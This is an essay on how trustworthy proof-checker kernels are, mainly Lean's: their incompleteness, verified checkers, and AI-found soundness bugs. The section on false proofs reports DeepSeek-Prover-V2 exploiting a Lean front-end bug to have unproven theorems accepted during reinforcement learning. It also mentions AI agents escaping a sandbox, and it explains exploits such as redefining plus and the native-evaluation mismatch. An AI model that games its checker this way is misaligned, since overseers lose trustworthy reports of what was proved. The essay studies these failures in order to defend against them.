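Proof irrelevance lets f(0) keep unfolding even when the accessibility proof h is only an assumption. Without proof irrelevance, f(0) would be stuck, because h is just a name and has no layers for f to use up. But from h one can build another proof h′ of the same formula that does have an outer layer, and proof irrelevance makes h′ definitionally equal to h. The same construction works on the proof inside that layer, so f never runs out of layers.

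For Lean's theory as written on paper, no program can decide, for every expression and formula, whether the expression is a proof of the formula. This differs from the previous section, where a program could decide whether a list of formulas is a proof. Blanqui and Vaishnav conclude that any checker for Lean that always stops must be incomplete, which means that it fails to accept some valid proofs.

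### A test that misses some equalities

Lean's kernel replaces the full relation with a simpler test, which tries a limited range of comparisons and returns "no" if none succeeds. Every "yes" is correct according to the theory, but some "no" results are wrong.

The test is also not *transitive*. It can find that A equals B and that B equals C, and yet fail to find that A equals C. Broekhoff (2025), in *Don’t trust, verify*, gives an example based on the function f, which strictly takes two inputs, a number and a proof that the number is accessible:

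- A is f(0, h).
- B is f(0, h′), where h′ is the proof with an outer layer.
- C is f(1, h″), where h″ is the proof inside that layer.

A equals B because the two expressions differ only in containing different proofs of the same formula. B equals C because f can take one step by removing the outer layer of h′. But when the kernel compares A with C directly, it can't take a step from A because h has no outer layer to remove, and it can't match the expressions as they stand because the numbers 0 and 1 differ. It would have to find the intermediate expression B. Broekhoff gives a second example in which the accessibility assumption is true, so the problem is not confined to proofs with contradictory assumptions.

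Carneiro calls such failures extremely rare in practice. Users can work around them by inserting an identity function, which returns its input unchanged but has a declared type that mentions B. The kernel then compares A with B and B with C, and both comparisons succeed.

This repair works in general. "A and C are definitionally equal" means that some chain of permitted steps leads from A to C. If the proof object included the whole chain, with the rule for each step, the kernel would only have to check the steps one at a time, as in the seven-line table, and proof checking would be decidable again. Lean leaves the chains out because they would make many proofs enormous. The kernel also couldn't search for a missing chain up to some safe maximum length, because no program can calculate that length, for the same reason that none can calculate a limit on the length of proofs.

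If the kernel fails to recognise that two expressions are definitionally equal, it can reject a valid proof, but this failure does not make it accept an invalid one. Carneiro's proof that Lean is consistent interprets every expression as a set, so that definitionally equal expressions stand for the same set. The proof assumes that standard set theory, with some additional axioms about very large infinite sets, is consistent. A kernel that recognises only some of the definitional equalities still proves only theorems of a consistent theory, though it may not prove all of them. For a safety proof, this means someone may have to add detail to a correct proof and submit it again.

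The argument holds only if the rest of the kernel does not treat a "no" as proof that two things differ, or a failure to find an answer as an answer. Lean 4.34.0 also fixed a function that reported "this is not a proposition" when it could not determine whether something was one, which caused the kernel to skip a check it needed.

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs independently written Lean checkers on a set of tests. Its page *Checker "sonanoda"* illustrates the difference between completeness and soundness. Sonanoda is an experimental checker that takes a shortcut when it compares proofs. It accepted 100 of the 102 valid test proofs and rejected all 49 invalid ones. The two failures on valid proofs are completeness problems, which are a nuisance to users, but accepting even one invalid proof would have been a soundness bug. Passing the 49 tests doesn't prove that sonanoda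 is sound.

### Limits on time and memory

Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand showed that some computations never end in theories like Lean's. Carneiro's paper *Lean4Lean* includes an example in which this happens while the kernel is comparing an expression with the number 1. The official kernel uses timeouts and depth limits to stop many such computations. The paper describes a second checker, also called Lean4Lean, that Carneiro wrote in Lean itself. It stops the check after 1,000 nested calls to its main functions. That limit has been high enough to check all of Mathlib, the large community library of mathematics in Lean. In Carneiro's 2024 measurements, checking Mathlib took the official kernel about 45 minutes and Lean4Lean about 59.

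Memory needs a limit too. The short formula 2^(2^40) stands for a number that would fill about 137 gigabytes. Since version 4.34.0, Lean's kernel does not compute natural numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes, which is enough for over 300 million decimal digits. According to the release notes, a short proof could otherwise make the kernel compute a number that takes up many gigabytes. Users who need larger numbers can raise the limit.

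A step-by-step checker has less need for such rules, because its work depends on the length of the proof. An untrusted AI could disrupt a checker with a very short submission that takes hours to check, even if it never gets a false theorem accepted.

With limits of this kind, the same proof may pass under one setting and fail under another, so it helps if a checker distinguishes a wrong proof from a check it could not finish. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a checker that rejects a proof it finds faulty but *declines* one that uses features it does not support.

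### The cache that assumed transitivity

Checking a large proof involves repeating many comparisons, so Lean's kernel records the ones that succeed. Until version 4.34.0, it stored them in a *union-find* structure, which groups expressions and merges two groups when a member of one equals a member of the other. After the kernel had found that A equals B and that B equals C, all three were in the same group. If it then compared A with C, it returned "yes" because they shared a group, without running the equality test. If it compared A with C first, it ran the test and returned "no".

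The structure is correct for a transitive relation, but the kernel's test is not transitive. The extra "yes" was still correct, because definitional equality in the theory is transitive and so A does equal C. However, the answer now depended on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier, while other parts of the kernel relied on getting the same answer each time.

This affected inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. For example, the natural numbers are built from 0 and s. For each inductive type, the kernel generates a *recursor*, the function behind proofs by induction and recursive definitions, and rules for computing with it. A specially constructed input could produce a recursor whose type disagreed with its computation rule. That mismatch could then be used to prove False, a formula that should have no proof and from which any other formula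 follows.

The fix, issue #14806 in Lean's records, replaced the groups with a plain list of the pairs that had passed the test. The kernel now tests A and C against each other, and the result depends only on those two expressions, not on earlier tests. The developers also made the kernel type-check the recursors it generates, which makes it more likely to catch a similar inconsistency from another source.

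Experts had known since at least Carneiro's 2019 thesis that the test was not transitive. When a user asked about this on Lean's discussion forum in November 2024 (*Is defeq transitive?*, Weber 2024), another user answered "No" a minute later and pointed to the relevant section of the thesis. Yet the cache stayed in the kernel, and Carneiro's 2024 slides list union-find caching among the techniques that Lean4Lean copied from the kernel. The proof that an incomplete test is safe was correct, but it did not cover the code that stored the test's results, which contained the bug. An independent checker offers less protection against such a mistake if its author follows the original design closely.

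### How much belongs in the kernel

Checkers that only match steps can be very small. The Metamath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro cite has 300 to 350 lines of Python, and HOL Light's kernel is one file of about 500 lines. Lean's kernel is a directory of C++ files, with code for the evaluator, the equality test, inductive types and large numbers. A June 2026 presentation from Lean calls it small, which is fair compared with the rest of Lean. Rocq's kernel is also large. Carneiro writes that Lean's designers wanted a leaner kernel partly because soundness bugs were periodically reported in Rocq. He attributes those bugs to the many interacting features in Rocq's kernel. Line counts also leave out the software a kernel runs on, such as GMP or Lean's memory manager.

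In his July 2026 post *Why is it all in the kernel?* on the blog Machine Logic, Paulson asks why a kernel should handle nested inductive types at all. A bug in how Lean's kernel handled them had just led it to accept a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. In Isabelle and the HOL systems, programs outside the kernel build inductive types and recursive functions out of simpler notions and prove that they behave as they should. A mistake in one of those programs produces an error message, whereas a mistake in the corresponding code in Lean or Rocq can produce a false theorem. Paulson notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

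The best argument for the richer kernels comes from *dependent types*, which are types that depend on values. Blanqui and Vaishnav use the example of lists of a fixed length. Joining two lists of length 2 gives a list of length 2 + 2. If another function requires a list of length 4, the types "list of length 2 + 2" and "list of length 4" should match, and the Lean and Rocq kernels can confirm this by computing 2 + 2. Without this computation, the user has to insert a *cast*, an operation that takes a proof that two types are equal and moves an expression from one to the other. Casts soon accumulate, and users then have to prove things about them. Simple type theory, the logic of the HOL systems, avoids this problem because its types can't depend on values, but users then have to state the lengths of lists in separate theorems.

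Computation also keeps proof objects to a manageable size, which matters for systems that store them for others to recheck. Paulson notes that Coq users have many other tricks to reduce the burden. *From formal proofs to mathematical proofs* proposes going further than Lean by building decision procedures into definitional equality, so that the kernel would settle whole classes of routine statements without any written proof.

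Lean's history partly supports Paulson. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel throughout its release history. Lean 4's kernel added built-in arithmetic, nested inductive types and another feature for speed, and these additions introduced soundness bugs. But Lean 4 has many more users, and in 2026 people began using AI to search its kernel for bugs, so part of the difference may be that more people were looking.

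A larger kernel also makes it harder to write an independent checker. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the guide mentioned above, says that Lean's kernel is still small enough for others to reimplement, and the June 2026 presentation lists versions in Rust and in Lean. Each needs its own evaluator, equality test and way to handle large numbers, none of which the Metamath checker needs.

If AI systems write the proofs, convenience for human authors matters less. An AI can insert casts and spell out steps that a person would find too tedious, which strengthens the case for a simple kernel. Proof size and existing libraries would still matter. Mathlib took years to build and relies on definitional equality throughout, so a safety proof that uses it needs a kernel that can check these equalities by computation.

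## Proving the checker correct

A kernel is a program, so its developers can try to prove that it is sound: for every input and every formula A, if the kernel accepts the input as a proof of A, then A is derivable in the kernel's logic. Several groups have proved such theorems, and for the simpler logics their proofs cover the kernel's machine code. Lean and Rocq have the largest kernels and are the furthest from a complete proof.

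### Two separate guarantees

A correctness theorem for a kernel shows that the program implements a set of rules, but not that the rules are sound. A correct kernel for a contradictory logic will certify every formula, and a consistent logic can have a faulty kernel. Kang and Kim stress that the soundness of the logic does not imply the soundness of the kernel, or vice versa.

To trust an accepted safety claim, we need a correct kernel and a consistent logic. If the kernel is correct, any claim it accepts is derivable in the logic. If the logic is also consistent, any universal claim derivable in it is true. Proving the kernel correct is ordinary program verification, which is laborious but faces no obstacle in principle. Proving the logic consistent is limited by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

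### Why consistency needs a stronger system

Let T be a consistent system with a decidable set of axioms and enough arithmetic, and let Con(T) be the formula stating that T has no proof of a contradiction. Gödel's theorem is that T does not prove Con(T). Gödel used the fact that arithmetic can describe computations, including the checking of proofs. He constructed a formula G that T proves equivalent to "G has no proof in T". The rest of the argument is short:

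1. Suppose T proves G. Then some list of formulas is a proof of G, and T can confirm this by a finite calculation. So T proves "G has a proof in T".
2. From G itself, T also proves "G has no proof in T". So T is inconsistent.
3. Therefore, if T is consistent, G has no proof in T.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are elementary reasoning about finite lists of symbols, which T can carry out. So T proves Con(T) → G.
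5. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G by modus ponens, and by steps 1 and 2 it would be inconsistent.

A proof of Con(T) in T would give little reason to trust T, because an inconsistent system proves every formula, including that one. A stronger system can prove that T is consistent, usually by constructing sets for which all of T's axioms are true. But then the stronger system's consistency is in question, and at some point people have to assume that a system is consistent without proving it.

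The theorem also limits what a proof assistant can prove about its own kernel. If Lean could prove both that its kernel never accepts a proof of False and that the kernel accepts some proof of every theorem of Lean's logic, it could prove its own consistency. Carneiro concludes that nothing implying Lean's unconditional soundness is directly provable in Lean. The weaker theorem, that the kernel accepts only what the logic can derive, could still be proved.

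### From HOL Light to machine code

John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, described the first of these projects in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006). Inside HOL Light, he built a detailed model of the kernel and proved that everything the model derives is true when types stand for sets.

John Harrison worked around Gödel's theorem by using a stronger system to prove a weaker one consistent, and he did this in two ways. First, he removed the axiom of infinity from the logic under study. The remaining logic has a model in which every type is a finite set, and full HOL can construct that model. Second, he kept the axiom of infinity and gave HOL Light an extra axiom, which in effect provides a much larger infinite set. With this axiom he proved that ordinary HOL is consistent.

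Harrison's model of the HOL Light kernel left out the mechanisms for defining new constants and types, and it did not cover the kernel's actual OCaml code. At the time, OCaml let a program overwrite the characters of an existing string. HOL Light stores the names of constants as strings, so a user's code could change the name of a constant inside a finished theorem. A proof about the rules of inference does not exclude this.

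Using HOL Light to check a proof about HOL Light is also somewhat circular. A bug in the kernel could let through a false proof that the kernel has no bugs. An honest author is unlikely to write such a proof, because it would have to trigger the bug by accident, but a hostile author could write one on purpose. If an untrusted AI writes a correctness proof for a kernel, people should therefore check that proof in a different system.

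Jared Davis built *Milawa*, the subject of his 2009 thesis, from a small checker for a simple logic of recursive functions. He used it to check a proof that a second, more capable checker accepts only formulas that the first could also prove. He then repeated this with more powerful checkers, so users could use the more convenient last checker while trusting only the first. Davis and Magnus Myreen later used HOL4, a relative of HOL Light, to prove that the first checker accepts only true formulas. Their proof covers the machine code that runs it. Milawa's logic is weak enough for HOL4 to prove it sound without an extra axiom. The result still depends on HOL4 and on the processor matching its mathematical description.

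*Candle* (2022) does the same for a logic that many people use. Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell rebuilt HOL Light in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a correctness proof. They proved in HOL4 that every theorem the machine-code program exports is valid in higher-order logic. The proof covers the kernel and the compiler. It also covers CakeML's protection of the "theorem" type, which users of other LCF systems have to take on trust. The proof needs an assumption like Harrison's, that there are sets large enough to interpret the logic, and users still have to trust the operating system and the hardware.

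### Rocq and Lean

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a project to develop a verified checker for Rocq, written in Rocq. Its soundness proof assumes *normalisation*, meaning that every computation in Rocq's type theory eventually stops. In theories like this, normalisation implies consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Rocq cannot prove it if Rocq is consistent. MetaRocq therefore takes it as an axiom. According to Carneiro's 2024 comparison, MetaRocq also assumed that Rocq's *guard checker*, which checks that recursive functions stop, is correct, although it had caused soundness bugs. At that time the verified checker could not process Rocq's standard library because it lacked two features. It does have a completeness proof, which is impossible for a Lean checker that always stops.

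Carneiro first made Lean4Lean capable of checking all of Mathlib and then started to prove it correct. The proof centres on four functions that the rest of the checker calls. One tests definitional equality, two simplify expressions and one works out types. The equality test must return "yes" only if the two expressions are definitionally equal in Lean's theory. A "no" does not guarantee that they are unequal, because the test is incomplete.

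Carneiro reports that all four functions meet their specifications, apart from the parts listed below. Because Lean's theory does not have normalisation, he relied on Lean4Lean's limit on nested calls, which makes every check stop, and proved the result by induction on the depth of the calls. The abstract of his January 2026 POPL talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, also describes large parts of the checker as verified and some of the theory as open.

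Three of the gaps affect what the proof can guarantee:

- **Adding theorems.** The kernel keeps a growing list of accepted definitions and theorems, called the *environment*. The proof covers checking against a fixed environment but not the function that adds to it. Carneiro considers this the most significant gap, because nobody can use the kernel without that function.
- **Inductive types.** Lean4Lean checks them in practice, but Carneiro has yet to specify which constants and equations a valid inductive type may add. He calls this the largest remaining piece of work on the theory, and it was still unfinished in the autumn of 2026.
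- **Unique typing.** This is the claim that if an expression has two types, they are definitionally equal. The checker's correctness needs it in some form. Carneiro's 2019 thesis contained a proof, but one of its lemmas is wrong, so he now lists the claim as a conjecture.

The error doesn't invalidate the thesis's consistency proof, because constructing the model doesn't require unique typing. But the proof is about Lean 3, and nested inductive types, such as a tree whose nodes hold lists of trees, changed the theory enough that the proof doesn't apply directly to Lean 4. Sebastian Ullrich's 2023 thesis covers some of the changes.

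The gap for inductive types has already mattered, because the bug behind the false refutation of the Collatz conjecture was in this part of the kernel. The cache that assumed transitivity is a subtler case, because all its answers satisfied the specification of the equality test. To rule out the resulting contradiction, the proof would also have to cover the recursors that the kernel generates for inductive types.

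Lean4Lean does the same things as the C++ kernel in the same order, so Carneiro hopes that verifying it will be strong evidence about the kernel too. This similarity also makes Lean4Lean less useful as an independent check. According to Lean's Kernel Arena page for the checker, it is "not really an independent implementation" and probably shares some bugs with the original. In the tests on that page, it rejected all 97 invalid proofs and also 7 of the 150 valid ones.

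### What failed proofs revealed

Even an unfinished correctness proof can expose bugs. MetaRocq revealed one in Rocq related to *strengthening*, the principle that removing an unused assumption should not affect whether two expressions are definitionally equal. Carneiro notes that this principle is not trivial, though it sounds obvious.

Carneiro found a soundness bug in Lean in the same way. Lean stores a 64-bit summary with each expression, including information about its variables, so that the kernel can skip some work on expressions without variables. He needed to prove that this summary is always right and could not. When an expression was nested too deeply for the summary, the code printed an error message and continued with the value 0, which meant "no variables".

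To exploit this, he used *universe levels*, the numbers by which Lean ranks types so that no type can contain itself. If u is a level, max(0, u) is the same level. Wrapping u in this operation 2^24 (about 16.8 million) times still gives u, but Lean now treated the result as containing no variable. One can then derive that the wrapped versions of any two levels u and v are equal, and so that level 0 equals level 1, which makes Lean's logic inconsistent. Ordinary testing was unlikely to find this bug, because someone would have to think of trying an expression nested 16.8 million deep.

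Lean's developers fixed the exploit by making the program crash in such cases. The fix has left a gap in Carneiro's proof, which relies on an assumption about the summary that is false in Lean's logic. The inputs that would make the assumption fail can no longer arise, but the proof still needs repair before anyone can cite it as a guarantee.

The work also exposed a missing check in Lean's built-in arithmetic. The official kernel uses its fast addition routine for any function called `Nat.add`, without checking that the function is addition. Lean4Lean first checks the two equations that define addition, because otherwise Carneiro could not have proved the fast routine sound. He calls the official kernel's behaviour technically unsound, but exploiting it would require replacing Lean's basic library, which Lean does not support.

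### Who checks the checker?

Sceptics can reply that each of these proofs also needs a checker. Ken Thompson gave the best-known version of this worry in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler that inserts a secret password when it compiles the login program, and inserts both tricks again when it compiles a new version of the compiler. The attacker can then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source of either program will find nothing wrong, and recompiling them with the infected compiler will put the tricks back.

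A malicious compiler could recognise the source code of a proof checker's kernel and produce a program that accepts one particular false theorem. Even a flawless proof about the source code would not rule this out, because it does not cover the compiled program. An attacker could also tamper with the operating system or the processor.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) uses this argument against machine-checked mathematics. In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, criticise it and use its ideas elsewhere. They thought formal verification of programs lacked such a process. The new article responds to OpenAI's release of 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, 162 of which had proofs that Lean had checked.

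DeMillo and Lipton argue that to accept those 162 results, a mathematician must trust the language model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the version of Lean and the engineers who wrote its kernel. They say that automation has hidden the need for trust without removing it. They also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one false statement in a shared library lets anyone prove anything and can affect every proof that builds on the library.

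A reader does not need to trust the model's reasoning, because the kernel runs the same tests no matter who wrote the proof. The translation affects whether the formal statement has the intended meaning, but a clumsy translation cannot make an invalid proof valid. The reader must still trust the kernel, the compiler and the machine, and *Lean4Lean* does not address the compiler or the machine.

### What moving trust achieves

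Kang and Kim agree with DeMillo and Lipton that a proof only moves the risk elsewhere, but they disagree about whether the move is worth making. Kang and Kim accept consistency because one shared assumption replaces a new one for each system, and the same reasoning applies to the kernel. Passing tests can't prove a kernel correct, but thousands of people have a reason to look for a counterexample, which is rarely true of a single lift controller.

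DeMillo and Lipton point out that when proofs share a kernel, a single bug in it puts all of them in doubt at once. Stored proof objects limit the damage, because once the developers have fixed the bug, users can run all the old proofs through the new kernel. Most will pass, and the ones that fail need investigation. Rechecking doesn't help if someone has already acted on a false safety proof.

Thompson's attack also requires control over the compiler or the machine. An AI that can only submit proof objects to a sealed checker does not have this control, though an AI that also maintains the checker's compiler might. Candle's theorem is about machine code, so a compromised compiler could not change the checker without making the theorem false. However, HOL4 itself could have been compromised when it checked that theorem. For compilers in general, David A. Wheeler proposed compiling the same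 compiler source by way of a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the final programs bit by bit. A backdoor shows up as a difference unless both compilers contain it.

Independent checkers apply the same idea to kernels. DeMillo and Lipton dismiss them on the grounds that Nanoda, a Lean checker written in Rust, missed the false Collatz proof because of "shared architectural blind spots". But according to the release notes for version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026), Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug. Kumar, the Candle co-author, discovered that bug and showed that one proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in Nanoda. A shared weakness is more plausible for a different bug, fixed in version 4.34.0. According to the Lean release notes, Nanoda also accepted the false proof that exploited this bug, though the developers believe that Lean4Lean does not have it. A second checker therefore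 makes an attack harder, since the attacker has to defeat both, but not impossible.

An extra checker is much easier to write and verify if the logic is simple. *AI-written Metamath verifier take II* (Goertzel, May 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex helped complete a Metamath checker in Lean that Carneiro had begun. Goertzel also added about 70 tests, most of them AI-generated, to an existing test suite. The result is self-reported, and he calls the checker "plausibly correct". If AI systems can do this kind of work reliably, verified checkers may take little enough effort to produce that people can run several.

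### Translation into a simpler logic

Lean's developers could also keep the language its users like and translate finished proofs into a simpler one for a small verified kernel to check. The translator can be large and untrusted, because a translation mistake normally makes the proof fail the check.

Joachim Breitner's project *lean-inductive-models* is a step in this direction for inductive types. Software outside the kernel would build each new type from existing ones, as it does in the HOL systems, so nobody would have to trust the kernel to generate recursors. For example, one could define the natural numbers as lists whose items are all the same. Zero is the empty list, s(n) is the list n with one more item, and the recursor for lists serves as the recursor for numbers. The kernel then has to check only ordinary definitions, which it can already do.

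Lean 3 took this approach by simulating nested inductive types with simpler ones outside the kernel. According to Carneiro, this was slow and did not cover every type that users wanted to declare, so Lean 4 moved the work into the kernel, which led to bugs. Speed matters less for a translation used only in the final check than for one that runs whenever a user edits a file, but the translation would still have to cover everything that Mathlib uses.

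The translator would also have to preserve the meaning of the theorem. If it turns "the doors never open while the lift is moving" into a weaker statement, the simple kernel may correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Someone therefore has to verify the part that translates statements and definitions, or read its output, but the part that translates proofs can remain untrusted.

### Is an unreadable proof any use?

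DeMillo and Lipton also raise an objection that would apply even if every kernel were perfect. They write that a machine-checked proof conveys a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". They value proofs for the methods that other people can learn and reuse. They put a proof's usefulness at "effectively zero" if a graduate student cannot get a new idea out of it.

This argument is about the purpose of mathematics, and it is much weaker when applied to safety. A passenger wants to know whether the lift doors can open between floors, so the valuable part of the proof is the yes-or-no answer. A proof with hundreds of tedious cases can provide that answer without teaching anyone anything. DeMillo and Lipton do not want to ban long, boring calculations or machine-assisted case analysis, and many safety proofs consist largely of these.

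Still, people who read a proof can notice bad definitions in it. DeMillo and Lipton give the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. V − E + F is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians argued over such cases for about a century before they settled which solids the theorem was about. If nobody reads a safety proof, people have to examine its definitions separately.

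Understanding also matters when a proof attempt fails. DeMillo and Lipton complain that the program verifiers of the 1980s left their users with unreadable partial proofs and no idea what to fix. If an AI fails to prove that a modified lift controller is safe, the controller's engineers will need a readable account of where the attempt got stuck to tell whether the modification is at fault.

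## Attempts to get false proofs accepted

Nobody has finished a correctness proof for the kernel of Lean, the proof assistant that AI developers use most. Other evidence about its reliability comes from attempts to make it accept false proofs. Some researchers have set AI systems to look for bugs, and at least one AI system exploited a bug during training without anyone asking it to.

Some of these failures happen outside the kernel, in the front end or the compiler. In these cases Lean reports success, but the kernel has checked a different theorem or none at all. A careful procedure for receiving proofs can prevent this. In other failures, the kernel itself accepts a proof of a false statement, and the same procedure gives much less protection.

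### "No errors" without a proof

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes Lean proofs. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, and rewarded it when Lean accepted a proof. In May 2025, Lean users were discussing a solution it had produced for a standard set of competition problems, because the solution was not a proof.

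*A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025), a discussion on Lean's forum, examines a model's attempt to prove that if n non-negative numbers have product 1, then their sum is at least n. At a crucial step, the model used `apply?`, a command that searches the library and suggests lemmas. The command doesn't prove anything, so Lean should have reported an incomplete proof. Because of a bug in the front end, Lean reported no error and left the theorem out of its records without sending it to the kernel to be checked.

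Several people said that DeepSeek should have used lean4checker, a tool that reads Lean's stored results and runs them through the kernel again. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, replied that this would not have been enough, because lean4checker does not check that the theorem exists and would have reported no errors in a file that lacked it.

The model could have learned the trick without planning to deceive anyone. Rute points out that a system that tries millions of things in Lean can hit on a bug at random and then learn to use it repeatedly. GasStationManager, a pseudonymous developer, thinks the model had probably learned to use the trick in similar situations. The developer also worries that this kind of training gives models an incentive to break the checker, and that their makers get no signal when a model succeeds.

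As one remedy, GasStationManager suggests planting false statements, or pairs of a statement and its negation, among the training problems. If the model "proves" a false statement or both halves of a pair, the checker has a bug. But if trainers discard the models they catch this way, the remaining models may be those that avoid the planted problems. Jason Rute adds that a language model may not attempt a blatantly false statement, so the planted ones would have to be plausible.

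GasStationManager also asked two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, to judge the DeepSeek proof by reading it, without access to Lean. Both noticed that `apply?` did not complete its step. However, o3 also reported nonexistent errors, Opus 4 missed some real errors, and both rejected another DeepSeek proof that Lean had correctly accepted. They did better on a few other proofs. Models like these can point out suspicious lines, but they are too unreliable to replace a checker.

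### Comparing the proof with a trusted statement

Rute gives a simpler example of a misleading success. A single line placed before a theorem can redefine the plus sign on natural numbers to mean multiplication, and Lean then accepts a theorem that it displays as 1 + 0 = 0. Accepting it is correct, because the formula the kernel received means 1 × 0 = 0. Lean's build command, lean4checker and the command that lists a theorem's axioms report no problems.

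Lean users had already written two tools to deal with such cases, an autograder by Rob Lewis and GasStationManager's *SafeVerify*. SafeVerify replays the submitted proof through the kernel, then checks that the submission contains a theorem with the same formal statement as the one in a reference file and uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. Rute wanted an official tool of this kind, and wanted Lean's developers to treat any failure in it as seriously as a kernel bug.

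Lean's reference manual now recommends a tool called *Comparator* for proofs from authors who may be hostile. It works as follows:

1. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. This file is the *challenge*.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is meant to keep hostile code away from the rest of the machine.
3. It exports the proof object to a file that contains only data. Lean's ordinary compiled files can also contain code.
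4. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the exported file has the right format and that the theorem's statement matches the challenge.
5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. It replays the proof through Lean's kernel, through Nanoda (the independent checker written in Rust), or through both.

The DeepSeek submission would fail at step 4 because the file would contain no theorem to compare with the challenge. The false addition would also fail there, because the plus sign still means addition in the challenge and the two statements would differ once exported.

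The manual also lists what the user still has to trust: that the challenge expresses what the user means, Lean's logic is sound, the sandbox is secure, Comparator works correctly, and no bug affects all the checkers at once. A capable AI might escape the sandbox. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped an isolated environment that OpenAI had tested.

Step 5 matters because Lean offers a shortcut called *native evaluation*. Instead of having the kernel compute something slowly, a proof can run compiled code and add an axiom stating that the result is correct. The user then has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a case where this trust was misplaced. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the company's researchers found a mismatch in a function for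 cutting pieces out of text. For an extremely distant starting position, the function's logical definition gave an empty piece, but the compiled version returned the whole text. This contradiction let them "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean showed its usual check marks beside the proof.

The kernel had no bug in this case, and the theorem's axiom list included the extra axiom for native evaluation. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days after the report. Lean's manual says that external checkers can't check proofs that use native evaluation, because they have no access to the compiler.

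A ban on native evaluation also rejects some honest proofs. When GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on the published solutions of another AI prover, Kimina, 11 failed because they used native evaluation, and all the others passed. GasStationManager examined one of the 11 with o3's help and found that it used native evaluation only to count the members of a small set.

### AI searches for bugs in kernels

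Comparator's last step relies on the kernels. In March 2026 Tristan Stérin tested several of them by asking Claude Opus 4.6 to prove False. The model found seven such proofs in Rocq, two in Nanoda, one in Lean4Lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Experts had given it better hints for some systems than for others, so these counts are not a ranking of the systems by reliability.

The official kernel had a clean record until that summer, when Lean's developers released fixes for eight soundness bugs between 22 July and 21 August 2026. The table draws on Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 and on the release notes in the Lean Language Reference titled *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* and *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*.

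| Defect, with number of the fix | Who or what found it | Needs hostile code in the kernel's process? | Gets past Comparator? | Does an independent checker catch it? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check for stray variables in one kind of definition (#14498) | Patrick Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | No | Unknown | Released 22 July |
| No check on unused arguments of nested types (#14577) | Ramana Kumar with AI assistance | No | Yes | Current Nanoda does, Lean4Lean did not | One hour after the report, released 28 July |
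| Fault in the module system (#14609) | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown | Released 10 August |
| Failure to recognise some types as possible propositions (#14613) | Unknown | No | Yes, unless Nanoda also runs | Nanoda does | Released 10 August |
| Clash with names that the kernel uses internally (#14616) | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown | Released 10 August |
| Order-dependent equality cache (#14806) | Daniel Selsam with OpenAI's internal models | No | Probably, unless Nanoda also runs | Nanoda does | Released 21 August |
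| Unclear cases treated as "not a proposition" (#14807) | Selsam with OpenAI's internal models | No | Probably, even if Nanoda also runs | Nanoda did not, Lean4Lean probably does | Released 21 August |
| Overflowing memory counter (#14838) | Selsam with OpenAI's internal models | Unknown | Unknown | Nanoda does | Released 21 August |

AI systems helped find at least five of the eight bugs. For most of them, Lean has published only the release date, so the table can't show how long users were exposed after someone first learned of each bug.

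The two "probably" entries are inferences, because Lean's notes do not mention Comparator for the last three bugs. The Lean Kernel Arena, the public test site for Lean checkers, now has exported files based on #14806 and #14807. Those exploits therefore remain intact after export, and Comparator would have passed them to a kernel that accepted them.

Hulin's bug is much less serious than the others that AI helped to find. It works only if the attacker's code runs in the same process as the kernel, and the Lean Language Reference points out that such code already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator keeps the author's code in the sandbox and runs the kernel outside it, so an attacker can't exploit the bug there.

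The memory counter bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for Lean programs, and not in its logic. The runtime counts how many parts of a program still use each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so it returned to zero after about 4.3 billion. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the runtime free an object that the kernel was still using, and use this to prove False. Now an object whose counter overflows stays in memory permanently. A proof that the kernel's source code follows Lean's rules would not have ruled out this bug. Nanoda was safe because it does not use Lean's runtime.

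### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

On 25 July 2026 Kumar published an apparently complete Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Both Lean's kernel and Nanoda accepted it. Kumar co-authored Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, and his company uses Candle, so he had an interest in drawing attention to bugs in unverified kernels.

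On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in the kernel, reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour and released it the same day. They later published a post-mortem, which skybrian excerpts at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.
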